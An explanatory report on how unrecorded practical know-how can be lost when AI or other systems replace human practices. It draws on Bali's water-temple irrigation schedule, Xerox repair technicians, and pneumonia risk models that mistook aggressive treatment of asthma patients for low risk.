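# Loss of uncodified practical knowledge when AI replaces undocumented human practices

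## What practical knowledge goes unrecorded, and how it is lost

Uncodified practical knowledge is know-how that guides work but is missing from manuals, records and datasets. Developers build artificial intelligence (AI) systems from records, meaning stored text, measurements and logs. If the records leave out part of what workers know, the system may lack it too, and that knowledge can disappear once the workers stop doing the job. Philosophers, sociologists and scholars of farming described parts of this problem long before anyone built such systems. Much of the evidence therefore comes from factories, ships and fields, and applies to AI only by analogy.

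Work-to-rule strikes give an everyday example. The strikers stay at their posts, follow every written rule and do nothing else. Austrian postal workers normally accept a parcel without weighing it when it is obviously light enough. During one dispute they obeyed the rule that all mail must be weighed, and by the second day unweighed mail filled the office. *Seeing Like a State* (Scott, 1998) describes a similar action at Caterpillar, the maker of heavy machinery. Workers went back to the engineers' procedures and dropped the quicker methods they had devised on the job, knowing that this would slow production and lower quality.

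Some of the slowdown in such strikes comes from withheld effort. British postal workers, for instance, used to arrive an hour early and work unpaid overtime, but stopped doing both during a dispute. The Caterpillar case is better evidence about practical knowledge because the strikers changed their methods as well as their effort.

### What people have not written down, and what they cannot

Tacit knowledge is the part of practical knowledge that its holders cannot fully put into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." People can pick out a familiar face among a million others, yet they usually cannot say how. Polanyi argued that they attend to the whole face and rely on many small clues without attending to them. People cannot feel some of these clues at all, such as the contractions of their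 own eye muscles.

The sociologist Harry Collins thought that Polanyi's term covered several different things. Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divides it into three kinds:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if somebody made the effort.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do and its owner cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a society and sharing its sense of what counts as right.

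Relational knowledge could be put into words, but its holders may be keeping it secret or, as Collins explains in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, may not realise what the other person needs to know. Collins's first study, published in 1974, followed scientists learning to build a new kind of laser, and much of what they had to learn from one another was relational. On a strict definition, such knowledge is not tacit. But until someone explains it, a newcomer can get it only by dealing with a person who has it. All three kinds feel the same to the learner and usually occur together, so nobody can tell them apart by introspection.

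Collins holds that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that they cannot do so for collective knowledge, "as far as we can foresee". On this account, a machine can do much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, because the people who buy and eat bread set that standard. Collins described this as a limit on what small advances on present knowledge can achieve, not as a prediction. The argument also predates recent large language models, which learn a good deal of social convention from text, so the limit may not be fixed.

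Other scholars doubt that collective tacit knowledge exists. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, the philosopher Stephen Turner objects that arguments like Collins's rest on confusing a claim about what is logically necessary with a factual claim about groups. He proposes instead that people's capacities to understand one another are fully social without any shared collective store. The disagreement matters less in practice than in theory, because on both accounts people acquire the knowledge by dealing with others, and a description of the finished work will not supply it.

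Scott calls practical knowledge *mētis*, a Greek word usually translated as "cunning". It covers the skills and acquired intelligence people use to respond to a changing natural and human environment. Scott stresses how local it is. A ship's captain can navigate the open sea by general rules, but hands over to a pilot at the harbour mouth because the pilot knows that port's sandbars, currents and traffic. Much of the pilot's knowledge would be useless in another port.

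Writing practical knowledge down tends to leave some of it out. According to legend, a Native American adviser told the first European settlers in New England to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. Scott thinks the settlers probably distorted the advice by reducing it to one sign. Native growers relied on many partly redundant signs, including the return of certain birds and the first hatch of mayflies, and a prudent planter would wait if the others did not match the oak. The written maxim is accurate, but it omits the other signs that planters used to check it.

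Some practical knowledge goes unrecorded because the people who have it guard it. Scott notes that guilds, gifted craftsmen and whole communities have often treated their skills as a monopoly. Institutions also keep knowledge out of the records when they distrust judgement. McLellan and Eyre, writing in 2025 about research on farming in poorer countries, argue that research protocols are built on the view that mechanical data collection is rigorous and anything that depends on human skill is suspect, so they leave field staff as little discretion as possible. The staff still need skill to get truthful answers, but the dataset contains no trace of it, so a system later trained on those data can't learn it from them.

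### How an omission can go unnoticed

Four things must happen for a replacement to cause lasting harm in this way. The records omit something that practitioners know and the work requires. Developers build an AI system from those records. The practice, meaning the regular way a person, team or community did the work, then stops. Nobody remains who would notice the omission. Otherwise, there is either no harm or harm that can be repaired.

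Whether the records omit something is a separate question from whether practitioners can describe it. Nobody can explain how to recognise a face, yet photographs contain the clues, and software trained on them recognises faces well. Scott gives an example of the opposite case, in which an older doctor stopped a student in the front hall of a quarantined house and told the student never to forget the odour, because it was the smell of diphtheria. The doctor could name the clue, but a system built from patients' charts would have no access to it. Private information is what a practitioner perceives and uses but the records do not contain, and it obstructs a learning system more directly than tacitness does.

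Factory automation is an older example of a system built without practitioners' knowledge. Engineers developed machine tools that followed numerical instructions, partly in the hope of doing without skilled machinists. Scott, drawing on the historian David Noble, argues that this hope failed because the engineers left out the small adjustments machinists make for changes in material, temperature and wear. "All you can do automatically is produce scrap," one operator said. Numerically controlled tools later became standard factory equipment, so the case is evidence only against removing the machinists. The harm was limited because machinists were still at the tools and everybody could see the scrap.

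Practices can stop when a substitute arrives, with or without AI. TABLE, a platform for debate about food systems, summarises a study of small maize farms in South Africa. Farmers there had managed the stem borer, an insect pest, by sowing in particular weather, placing ash or soil between the leaves, or sprinkling the plants with a mix of local herbs. Synthetic pesticides and genetically modified maize have replaced these methods.

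An omission is hardest to see when an AI system and its test are based on the same records. Developers usually score a system against reference labels, the answers they treat as correct. If these labels come from the same records, a clue missing from the records doesn't lower the system's score. An independent check on the outcome can reveal the omission. Laboratory tests can confirm diphtheria whatever the doctor smelled, and Scott grants that tests and measurements could verify nearly all the expert judgements in such stories. Where outcomes are slow, rare or hard to measure, the practitioners may be the only check.

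Many losses do no harm. Hardly anyone needs to light a fire with flint now that matches are cheap, and Scott observes that people often experienced such losses as liberation from drudgery. Older sea captains of the Bugis, a seafaring people of Indonesia, say that anyone can steer with charts and compasses. A loss does harm when the replacement still depends on the forgotten knowledge.

### Four kinds of loss

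Skill decay is a trained person's loss of ability through lack of practice. It is the easiest kind of loss to measure, since researchers can give the same people the same test twice. It also has the most direct evidence about AI, including a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. *Ontological deskilling* (Germenis, 2026), a review of the medical literature, gives the usual explanation, which is that delegating a task deprives clinicians of repetition and correction. Germenis distinguishes skill decay from distorted judgement due to automation bias, in which doctors give up a correct opinion because a machine has suggested a wrong one. Automation bias can affect someone whose skill is intact.

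In failed transmission, experts keep their skills but newcomers never acquire them, because the work that taught those skills is gone. Medical writers call this "never-skilling" when it happens to trainees who are introduced to AI too early. Testing current staff will not reveal the problem, and an organisation may discover it only when its experienced people retire. Crafts that depend on feel are most at risk. Scott points out that written instructions would hardly let a novice ride a bicycle on the first try, which is why such trades have relied on long apprenticeships.

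A coordinating community can also break up even though its members keep their individual abilities. Scott lived for a time in a Malaysian village where red ants were destroying the fruit of a prized mango tree. An elderly neighbour, Mat Isa, laid dried palm fronds where small black ants would nest in them, then moved the egg-filled fronds to the tree, and the black ants drove the red ones off. Older villagers remembered a similar method working once or twice before. Scott doubts that such knowledge could last without a stable community that exchanges it across generations. In other cases the community times joint action, as the Balinese water temples did by coordinating when villages flooded their fields. No single farmer holds that knowledge, so interviews with individual farmers may not reveal it.

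The fourth kind of loss concerns knowledge that its holders didn't know they had. Scott repeats a story from medical training about a doctor, working around 1900, who was remarkably good at spotting early syphilis but could not say how. Laboratory tests confirmed the diagnoses. Two colleagues watched the examinations for weeks until they and the doctor realised that the clue was a slight tremor of the patient's eyes. Scott heard the story by word of mouth, and it may have been embellished, but it illustrates why interviews cannot capture this kind of knowledge. The clue could be found only by observing the doctor's work, which had to happen while the doctor was still examining patients.

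Germenis argues that a skill may also lose its use while its holder keeps it in full. Precision medicine regroups patients by molecular mechanism, predicted risk or likely response to treatment, and AI systems produce some of the new groups. A doctor who learned to recognise diseases under the older categories may then find that the skill no longer fits the cases. The argument is philosophical and Germenis offers no measurements, but it matters to anyone who plans to preserve a practice by recording it, because the record can also go out of date.

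### The dispute over deskilling

Deskilling can mean a fall in the skill that a job requires or a fall in the skill that its workers have. The modern debate began with the first sense. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the American Marxist writer Harry Braverman argued that managers under capitalism keep the planning of work for themselves and leave workers with simplified tasks. His main example was Frederick Taylor, the engineer who founded "scientific management". Taylor had written that managers should gather the traditional knowledge of the workmen and reduce it to "rules, laws, formulae". Scott makes a similar argument and adds that the gain in control could matter to owners even where the gain in efficiency was small.

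Critics reply that technology creates skills as well as destroying them, and that firms can profit from giving workers more autonomy. US census figures give the critics some support. Operatives and labourers outside farming fell from 26 per cent of the workforce in 1900 to 12 per cent in 2000, while managers and proprietors rose from 6 to 11 per cent. Braverman argued that figures like these ignore the experience-based skills of farmers and farm labourers, who made up more than a third of the workforce in 1900. His argument is persuasive for uncodified knowledge, because a job title is a poor guide to what its holder knows. The sociologist Ken Kusterer found the same in factories, where machine operators in officially unskilled jobs had developed abilities without which production would have failed.

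Braverman thought it too simple to claim that work becomes steadily more menial, as Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out. Scholars in the same tradition now apply his analysis to AI. *Introduction* (Anderson, Ling and Brophy, 2026) presents an openly Marxist collection of essays marking the book's fiftieth anniversary, in which Satomi Mikamoto asks what happens when software takes over planning. In Taylor's factory, knowledge passed from workers to managers, so somebody still held it. If software does the planning, the managers may lose that knowledge too.

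In *Special issue: where do skills reside in agriculture?*, Glover and Sumberg (2025) introduce a set of papers and conclude that technological change brings new skills as well as the loss of old ones. They argue that skill belongs to techniques and production processes, to communities of practice such as occupations, and to the wider institutions of a technological culture, as well as to individuals, and they reject the idea that it is a stock each worker carries. One of the papers, by Thomas Daum, describes farm skills that networks of people and devices exercise together, with sensing done in one place and decisions made in another.

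If Glover and Sumberg are right, the argument that workers gain new skills does not settle whether a particular replacement is safe. A farm may gain people who can run drones and read data while losing the ability to recognise a pest in the field, and a count of total skills would show no decline. Tests of individual workers could also miss the loss if the skill depended on several people working together with familiar tools. For the same reason, rehiring one retired expert may not be enough to restore the practice.

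## Finding out what an undocumented practice does

Anyone who replaces a practice needs to know what it does, but the people who follow it may describe it only as custom or ritual. Planners in Bali met this problem in the 1970s, when they replaced rice farmers' shared timetable with a general rule. The episode involved no AI, so it is evidence by analogy, but the planners overlooked an effect that a system trained on each farm's harvest records could easily miss too.

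### Bali's water temples

Balinese farmers grow rice on terraces, which they flood through canals from rivers and springs. Farmers who share a water source belong to an association called a *subak*, a word that appears in eleventh-century inscriptions. The members agree on irrigation dates at their meetings. Where several subaks share water, their leaders settle the dates together at a regional water temple. *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback* (Lansing and Miller, 2004) describes ten subaks with 350 hectares of terraces below one weir. Their representatives meet at a temple once a year to choose a cropping pattern.

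The dates have to balance water supply against pest control. Fields need the most water at the start of a planting cycle, when farmers soak the dry soil, so the rivers may not supply enough if everybody plants on the same date. But rats, insects and plant diseases survive by moving from harvested fields to ones where rice is still growing. If farmers leave a large enough area fallow at the same time, the pests lose their habitat and their numbers fall sharply. Lansing and Miller report pest losses of about 1 per cent when neighbours harvest together and more than 50 per cent when farmers crop continually. As a compromise, each block of neighbouring subaks in Bali shares a planting date, and different blocks use different dates.

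In the early 1970s Indonesia was struggling to feed a growing population, so its government adopted the Green Revolution's high-yielding crop varieties, which farmers grow with fertiliser and pesticide. On the advice of consultants from the Asian Development Bank, it required Balinese farmers to grow two or three crops of the new rice a year, and the subaks could no longer set their own dates. By 1977 the new rice covered 70 per cent of southern Bali's terraces. Harvests rose, but district offices then began to report "chaos in the water scheduling" and "explosions of pest populations".

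Breeders responded with resistant rice varieties, but each failed in turn. IR-36 resisted the brown planthopper, an insect, but not tungro virus. Its successor, PB 50, reduced the virus but succumbed to a fungus. In some areas pests destroyed nearly the whole crop, and farmers remember the time as *poso*, meaning hunger and harvest failure. In 1985 the public works department of Tabanan, the largest rice-growing district, blamed continuous planting where water was plentiful and uncoordinated planting where it was short. *Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces* (Lansing, Thurner and colleagues, 2017) reports that harvests began to recover only when farmers resumed synchronised planting of their own accord. The Bank's evaluators later acknowledged this.

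Accounts differ on how soon the problems began. Lansing and his co-authors date the first reports of trouble to within two years and the steepest fall in output to between 1982 and 1985. *Balinese rice production*, an entry by Schill, Ran and Ospina in a database of ecological changes, describes a couple of decades of rising production before the problems came. A longer delay would have given other causes more time to build up.

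Farmers and priests had told the planners what the schedule was for. *The Blind Spot in the Green Revolution*, a teaching case by Wei, Burnside and Che-Castaldo, reports that the planners thought the temples had only a religious role and took the complaints for resistance to modernity. Official reports referred to a Balinese "rice cult". The US government funded the anthropologist Stephen Lansing to study the temples from 1983. According to the National Science Foundation's *SBE Nuggets*, he told development officials that the rituals were a working system of ecological management, but they carried on with their plan. The officials missed this knowledge because they discounted what they were told, not because it was tacit.

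### Testing the schedule by simulation

Lansing then worked with James Kremer, an ecologist who built computer models, to map 172 subaks along two rivers, the Oos and the Petanu. They wrote a program that calculated rainfall, river flow, irrigation demand, rice growth and pest numbers for each subak, month by month. To check it, they entered the actual rainfall and the schedules the subaks had followed, and compared the predicted harvests with the real ones. Over two harvests in 1989, the correlation was about 0.9.

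They next compared seven ways of coordinating the planting, from one date for all 172 subaks to a separate schedule for each. *Old Ways Restored after 'Experts' Fail*, a 1994 newspaper article reprinted by the International Water Management Institute, gives the main result. When every subak planted independently, pests eventually destroyed up to the whole crop. A single date starved the pests but left too little water. The temples' pattern did best with both traditional rice and the new varieties.

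In a further experiment, Lansing and Kremer started each simulated subak with a random schedule. At the end of every simulated year, each subak copied whichever of its four nearest neighbours had harvested most. Within about ten years the subaks settled into a pattern much like the real one, and the average harvest rose from 4.9 to 8.6 tonnes per hectare, as Wei and colleagues report. A good schedule could therefore have arisen by trial and error, without a designer who understood why it worked.

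Many farmers had probably returned to coordinated planting by 1989, so that year's comparison tested the model mainly under conditions in which pests did little damage. The model's prediction of near-total loss without coordination depends more on its assumptions about pests, though the prediction is consistent with the harvest failures of the 1980s.

The simulation changed minds at the Asian Development Bank, which had paid little attention to Lansing's account of the temples until Kremer joined the work. Officials then proposed installing the program in their own irrigation offices, arguing that it was too technical for farmers and that the offices controlled the dams anyway. Lansing and Kremer had built the program to explain a practice, but under this proposal it could have taken over the practice's decisions, using only the factors they had thought to include.

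### A planting game for two farmers

Lansing and Miller devised a much smaller model that shows the reason for the result, and the 2017 paper uses it again. Two farmers share a stream, and the upstream one has first claim on the water. Each plants on date A or date B, and a full harvest counts as 1. If both choose the same date, the downstream farmer runs short of water and loses a fraction δ of the crop. If they choose different dates, pests migrate between the fields and each farmer loses a fraction ρ. The table gives the upstream farmer's harvest first and the downstream farmer's second.

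| | Downstream plants on A | Downstream plants on B |
|---|---|---|
| **Upstream plants on A** | 1, 1 − δ | 1 − ρ, 1 − ρ |
| **Upstream plants on B** | 1 − ρ, 1 − ρ | 1, 1 − δ |

The two farmers harvest 2 − δ in total if they plant on the same date and 2 − 2ρ if they plant on different dates. If each picks a date at random, the dates match half the time, so the average total is 2 − δ/2 − ρ. Planting on the same date gives the larger total whenever ρ is greater than δ/2, because pests damage both crops and a water shortage damages only one.

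Suppose, for illustration, that δ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.4. The shared date then yields 1.5, while random dates yield 1.35 on average. If a pesticide cuts ρ to 0.1, the shared date still yields 1.5, but random dates yield 1.65 on average.

Officials could therefore have looked at harvests in the first years of spraying and concluded, correctly for those years, that the schedule was reducing yields. That conclusion fails once the pests recover. With δ at 0.5, the shared date is better again as soon as ρ rises above 0.25, and by then the farmers may have stopped coordinating. Earlier records would not have helped the officials much either. Pests took only about 1 per cent of the crop while farmers planted together, so the figures would have shown no pest problem for the schedule to solve. An AI developer whose data all come from years when a practice was working could likewise miss the problem it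 solves.

A larger total doesn't guarantee that both farmers want the shared date. With δ at 0.5 and ρ at 0.4, the downstream farmer harvests 0.5 by planting with the neighbour and 0.6 by planting at another time. Lansing and Miller calculate that the farmers will keep to a shared date without a further bargain only if ρ is at least as large as δ. Below that, the upstream farmer has to pass on some water. If this shifts 0.15 of the loss to the upstream farmer, the upstream harvest is 0.85 and the downstream harvest is 0.65. Both farmers then do better than their averages under random dates, 0.8 and 0.55. The practice thus includes a bargain about water as well as a calendar, and if a replacement reproduced only the dates, downstream farmers would have a reason to abandon them.

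Evidence from Bali fits this account. In 1998 researchers asked 150 farmers in ten subaks whether pests or water shortages were worse. Farmers at the upstream end of a subak worried about both about equally, while those in the middle and downstream worried almost entirely about water. Among six subaks that formed upstream and downstream pairs, the upstream farmers were more concerned about pests. Videotapes of monthly meetings between subak leaders show that they synchronised planting more in years of heavy pest damage and less in years of light rain. Because the leaders revised the schedule as conditions changed, a copy of one year's dates would not have captured how they made it.

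### Objections to the Balinese case

Janssen (2007), in *Coordination in irrigation systems*, re-examined the original simulation and found that the subaks' ability to organise themselves was sensitive to pest dynamics and to assumptions about how they make decisions. Lansing's own results partly agree. When Lansing and Miller lowered the pest damage in the simulation, only scattered neighbours coordinated. In a later model of 10,000 farms on a grid, farms that copied their most successful neighbour or the local majority soon reached good harvests, while farms that copied a random neighbour did worse. This sensitivity mainly weakens the claim that good schedules arise by themselves. It also matters to planners, because the value of a shared date depends on how much damage pests would do without it, and somebody has to measure that in the field.

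Anthropologists and historians have raised wider objections. *Comment on Lansing/de Vet's paper* (Hauser-Schäublin, 2012) presents them from the critics' side. Lansing describes farmers managing irrigation through their associations and temples, whereas Hauser-Schäublin and the historian Henk Schulte Nordholt argue that lords and dynasties took part. Hauser-Schäublin also accuses Lansing of choosing and reading historical sources to suit his theory. If the critics are right, the temples did not always coordinate planting on their own, and restoring them alone might not restore everything that once made the system work.

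The anthropologist Andrew Vayda's objection is more directly about what the schedule does. He accuses Lansing of "confirmation bias" for ruling out other explanations of the pest outbreaks from the start. New rice, fertiliser, pesticide and continuous planting were all introduced together, so we can't tell from the collapse which of them was to blame. Lansing has accepted that pesticides also kill the insects that prey on pests. Vayda adds that the two main insect pests of the period had been much less of a threat earlier, which makes it doubtful that the temples existed to control them.

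The recovery is better evidence than the collapse because, as Schill and colleagues note, many farmers kept the new rice, pesticides and fertiliser after the government lifted its restrictions. The improvement is therefore more likely to have come from the return to shared planting dates than from a return to old seed or methods. The rice varieties were also changing during those years, however, so they may have contributed. The area that farmers plant together also matters. Entomologists in Java found that synchronised planting controlled pests over 10 to 100 hectares but worked rather poorly over thousands of hectares after a long fallow, apparently because the pests' natural enemies returned too late.

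The temples may never have been meant to control pests, but a practice can have effects that nobody intended, and removing the practice removes those effects too.

### How to investigate a practice before replacing it

An investigation should start with the work as done, including the adjustments, shortcuts and conversations that get the result, rather than the work as described in manuals, job descriptions and official reports. Lansing shadowed a subak leader, went to temple meetings and joined representatives of more than 200 subaks at an annual festival. The order of the rituals varied by region and did not always match what was happening in the fields, so a study of one village's ceremonies would have been misleading. The practice's function became clearer from how the temples connected subaks along the same water.

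The anthropologist Julian Orr found a similar gap among technicians who repaired photocopiers for Xerox. Brown and Duguid retell the study in *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice* (1991). The company's manuals led technicians from an error code through a series of tests to a repair, as if following instructions were enough. Orr went with them on service calls and saw that machines often failed in ways the manuals did not cover. On one call, neither the technician nor a specialist who came to help could explain why the error codes did not match what the machine was doing. The two ran the machine repeatedly and told each other stories of earlier faults until they had a diagnosis. Much of the technicians' knowledge spread through such stories, which they swapped whenever they met.

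Orr's study also predates modern AI, so it applies only by analogy. It suggests that a diagnostic system trained on manuals and error codes would lack the knowledge in technicians' stories. Even a log of completed repairs might record the replaced part but omit the test runs and the conversation that led to the replacement. Interviews about the official procedure probably wouldn't bring out the stories either, because the technicians told them in the course of other work.

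The investigator can then ask what happens when people skip the practice. Almost every practice lapses at some time because of absence, bad weather or a dispute, and those lapses are evidence of what it does. Balinese farmers called agreed, synchronised schedules *kerta masa*, or "good timing". When everyone planted at will, they called it *tulak sumur*, or "reject the wellspring", and regarded it as rare and troublesome. A planner who had asked what went wrong under *tulak sumur* would have had an early warning.

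An investigator needs to put the same question separately to people at different points in a process, including those who receive its results. In the 1998 survey, most downstream farmers named water as the greater problem, so someone who spoke only to them might have concluded that the schedule existed to share water and that a new dam could replace it. The upstream farmers' worry about pests reveals that the schedule also served to control them. Structured interviews with experts can go further, but this simpler inquiry should come first because it shows which experts to interview and about what.

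The next step is to look for effects outside the unit that the organisation measures. The business school INSEAD describes in a teaching case how the government held competitions to reward the farmers with the best harvests. Each farm's harvest was a natural measure, but a fallow field also benefited the neighbours, who had fewer pests. A farmer who left the shared schedule could have had a better season while everyone around did worse. Similar effects are easy to overlook in other work. A nurse's visit to a ward may prevent a mistake that would have appeared in another department's figures, so testing the visit against the ward's own results would miss this benefit.

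This problem also limits statistical tests of whether experts know something that is not in the data, because these tests usually compare one person's judgement with the outcomes of that person's cases.

After that the investigator can simulate the practice or pause it on a small scale. Some customs do nothing useful, and a trial is the best way to find out. A trial in Bali tested modern official advice from the Ministry of Agriculture, which urged farmers to spread 125 kilograms of phosphate fertiliser per hectare for every crop. Lansing, Kremer and colleagues (2001) suspected that irrigation water already carried enough phosphate from the island's volcanic soil. *Volcanic fertilization of Balinese rice paddies* describes their blind experiment at three sites, where they applied 0, 25, 50 or 100 kilograms per hectare, with two plots for each dose at each site. Applying 25 kilograms raised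 harvests by 15 per cent on average, and larger doses added nothing further. Much of the extra phosphate washed into the rivers. When the researchers discussed the results with farmers, 17 subaks cut their use of the fertiliser.

The experiment also shows why a small pause can mislead. The unfertilised plots received water that probably contained phosphate from other farmers' fields. The researchers calculated that if everyone stopped fertilising and the concentration fell to that of upland springs, a low flow of water would supply only about half the phosphate the grain needed. So a single farmer could safely skip the fertiliser, but the whole island might not be able to. A pause can also affect the neighbours without the farmer noticing, for example when planting alone at a different time feeds their pests. A pause has to cover the whole area over which its effects spread, and the investigator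 has to measure the effects on neighbours as well.

A trial also has to last long enough for delayed effects to appear and include a bad year. Harvests in Bali rose when farmers first abandoned the schedule, so a one-season trial would have supported the government's plan, as would a trial in a year with few pests. When a long delay or a serious hazard makes a pause unsafe, simulation is the alternative, provided that its makers check it against real outcomes and vary the assumptions they are least sure of, as Janssen did with the pest dynamics. Janssen also published a version of the neighbour-copying model that other researchers can run, *Lansing-Kremer model of the Balinese irrigation system* (2014).

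Many practices combine useful parts with parts that do little, and a trial can tell them apart. Lansing has written that Balinese farmers sometimes accompany a widespread fallow with a ritual cremation of rats. The fallow probably does far more than the cremation to reduce the rats, and comparing fallows with and without the ceremony could test this. But a ceremony that has no effect on pests may still signal to everyone when to stop planting. In the two-farmer game, dates A and B are equally good, and the farmers only need a signal that both will follow. Lansing and Miller suggest that the temples provided this signal and did not need the power to enforce it, because farmers gained by complying. Another trusted signal could in principle replace it. If someone dropped the ceremony as superstition without providing another signal, farmers could stop fallowing together.

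Side-by-side trials can help people improve an inherited practice as well as defend it. In 2023 Balinese farmers compared uniformly flooded fields with fields that they flooded intermittently, adjusting the flooding as they went. Lansing, Kremer and colleagues report in *Adaptive irrigation management by Balinese farmers reduces greenhouse gas emissions* that the intermittently flooded fields yielded more rice.

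## Testing whether the data contain what practitioners know

Once an investigator knows what a practice does, someone has to test whether the records contain enough information for an AI system to do the same work. A high score on past cases does not settle this, because practitioners' knowledge may have affected the outcomes of those cases without appearing in the records. A well-known example of this problem with AI dates from the 1990s, when researchers were already training predictive models on patients' records.

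### Pneumonia and asthma in the 1990s

In the mid-1990s a project involving several institutions compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and low-risk patients treated at home, which costs less and is safer for them. The most accurate models were neural networks, which combine their inputs through so many numerical weights that people cannot readily see what they have learned. On one dataset a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a single weight. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so random guessing would give 0.5.

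The project also tried a system that produced readable rules. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) reports that the system learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious danger to pneumonia patients, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Staff had probably admitted most patients with asthma at once, some straight to intensive care. People with asthma also watch their breathing and seek help early. Fast, aggressive treatment had pushed their death rate below that of other patients.

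The team decided against using the neural network on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but nobody could tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, the network might have recommended sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same pattern, but its users could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it.

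In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which recorded 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom (10.86 per cent) had died. They used a generalised additive model, which fits a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results, so a doctor can see the effect of age or temperature on its own. Their version also included ten pairs of interacting features. On 4,352 patients kept aside for testing, it reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which are much harder to interpret.

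The new model also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, and anyone looking at its graphs could see this. An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower risk, which the project had missed in the 1990s. The researchers suspected that these patterns had the same cause as the asthma pattern.

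Someone who knows the practice still has to check a readable model. Any doctor would question the asthma rule, because doctors know that asthma is dangerous. If only a few experienced nurses had known of the danger, others might have mistaken the graph for a discovery.

According to Caruana, deleting asthma from the data before training does not solve the problem. This is probably because a model can learn the same pattern from related features, such as wheezing. Caruana also points out that the pattern is right for some purposes. An insurer estimating its costs would want the lower figure, because the patients will keep receiving the treatment that keeps them alive. The pattern is dangerous only if someone uses it to decide who gets that treatment.

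### How a good score can hide a dangerous model

The figures in this example are invented. A hospital has treated 500 pneumonia patients with asthma, all of them in intensive care, and 5 per cent died. Without intensive care, 25 per cent would have died. Among the hospital's other pneumonia patients, 11 per cent died. A model trained on these records predicts a 5 per cent risk of death for patients with asthma and an 11 per cent risk for everybody else. The hospital then starts sending home the patients with the lowest predicted risk, which would include the next 500 patients with asthma.

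| | Staff keep their habit | Hospital follows the model's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| **Where the 500 patients go** | Intensive care | Home |
| **Deaths the model predicts** | 25 | 25 |
| **Deaths that occur** | 25 | 125 |

The model's prediction is exactly right for past patients, and it would also be right for those the developers had set aside for testing, because staff treated them the same way. The 100 extra deaths come from ending the habit that made the prediction true.

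More records of the same kind would not help, because the hospital needs to know the death rate of patients with asthma who do not receive intensive care, and it has no such patients. Having a few could even mislead it. Suppose doctors had sent another 40 patients with asthma home because they looked well, and two of them died. A developer might mistake this 5 per cent death rate for the risk of sending any patient with asthma home, because the records do not include what the doctors saw when they chose those 40.

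### How developers deal with hidden treatment now

The pneumonia models predicted what van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, call risk "under current care", meaning the risk if doctors go on treating patients as they did when the data were collected. Models in current use still have this problem. QRISK3, which British family doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, but its developers ignored the statins that people started during the study period. Someone may therefore appear to be at low risk because similar people started taking statins during the study.

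Adding treatment to the model as another input doesn't solve the problem. A model built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand gives one woman on blood-pressure medication an 11 per cent risk of cardiovascular disease over five years. Changing her entry to "no medication" lowers the estimate to 8 per cent. This is not a reason for her to stop taking her tablets, because people on medication probably had a history of high blood pressure that raised their risk and that the model did not include.

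Van Geloven and colleagues recommend that developers decide in advance which treatment decision a model will support, then estimate the risk under each option, such as the risk if a patient does not start a drug. They call these estimates "predictions under interventions". Randomised trials provide the cleanest data because chance decides who gets the treatment, but they are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. Developers who use ordinary records have to include every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. This is hardest where doctors choose treatments because of something they never write down, so the best final check is a trial in which some hospitals use the model and others do not.

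A good score on historical data can't replace such a trial. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove for a simple case that such a score does not guarantee that a policy based on the model will help patients. In their hypothetical example, a cancer centre that has been giving everyone radiotherapy decides to give it only to patients with the longest predicted survival. Fast-growing tumours shorten survival but respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most. Because these patients then die sooner, the model's AUC goes up. According to *From algorithms to action*, the usual guidelines for validating cancer models don't protect against this.

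Some researchers think the criticism of ordinary prediction models has gone too far. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, object to a claim that models without causal reasoning are futile at best and harmful at worst. They reply that such models aim to estimate a person's risk, not to establish what would change it. Van Geloven and colleagues also accept that these models can help with care planning or psychological support. The two sides disagree less about a model meant to replace a practice, because its predictions will change what happens to people.

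### Judgement that leaks into the records

Practitioners' knowledge sometimes enters the records indirectly, through their decisions. In the pneumonia data, patients without a result for one common blood test had a lower risk of death. Caruana and colleagues infer that doctors tended not to order the test for people who looked healthy. A model trained on these data can therefore use the missing result as an indirect sign of how the patient looked. That sign is lost if doctors no longer decide which tests to order.

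The same thing happened with a widely used tool for the early detection of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports that the tool was apparently responding to tests and treatments that clinicians had already ordered. When researchers counted only predictions made before a blood culture was ordered, it gave higher risk scores to just 53 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis, so it performed well only once clinicians already suspected the condition.

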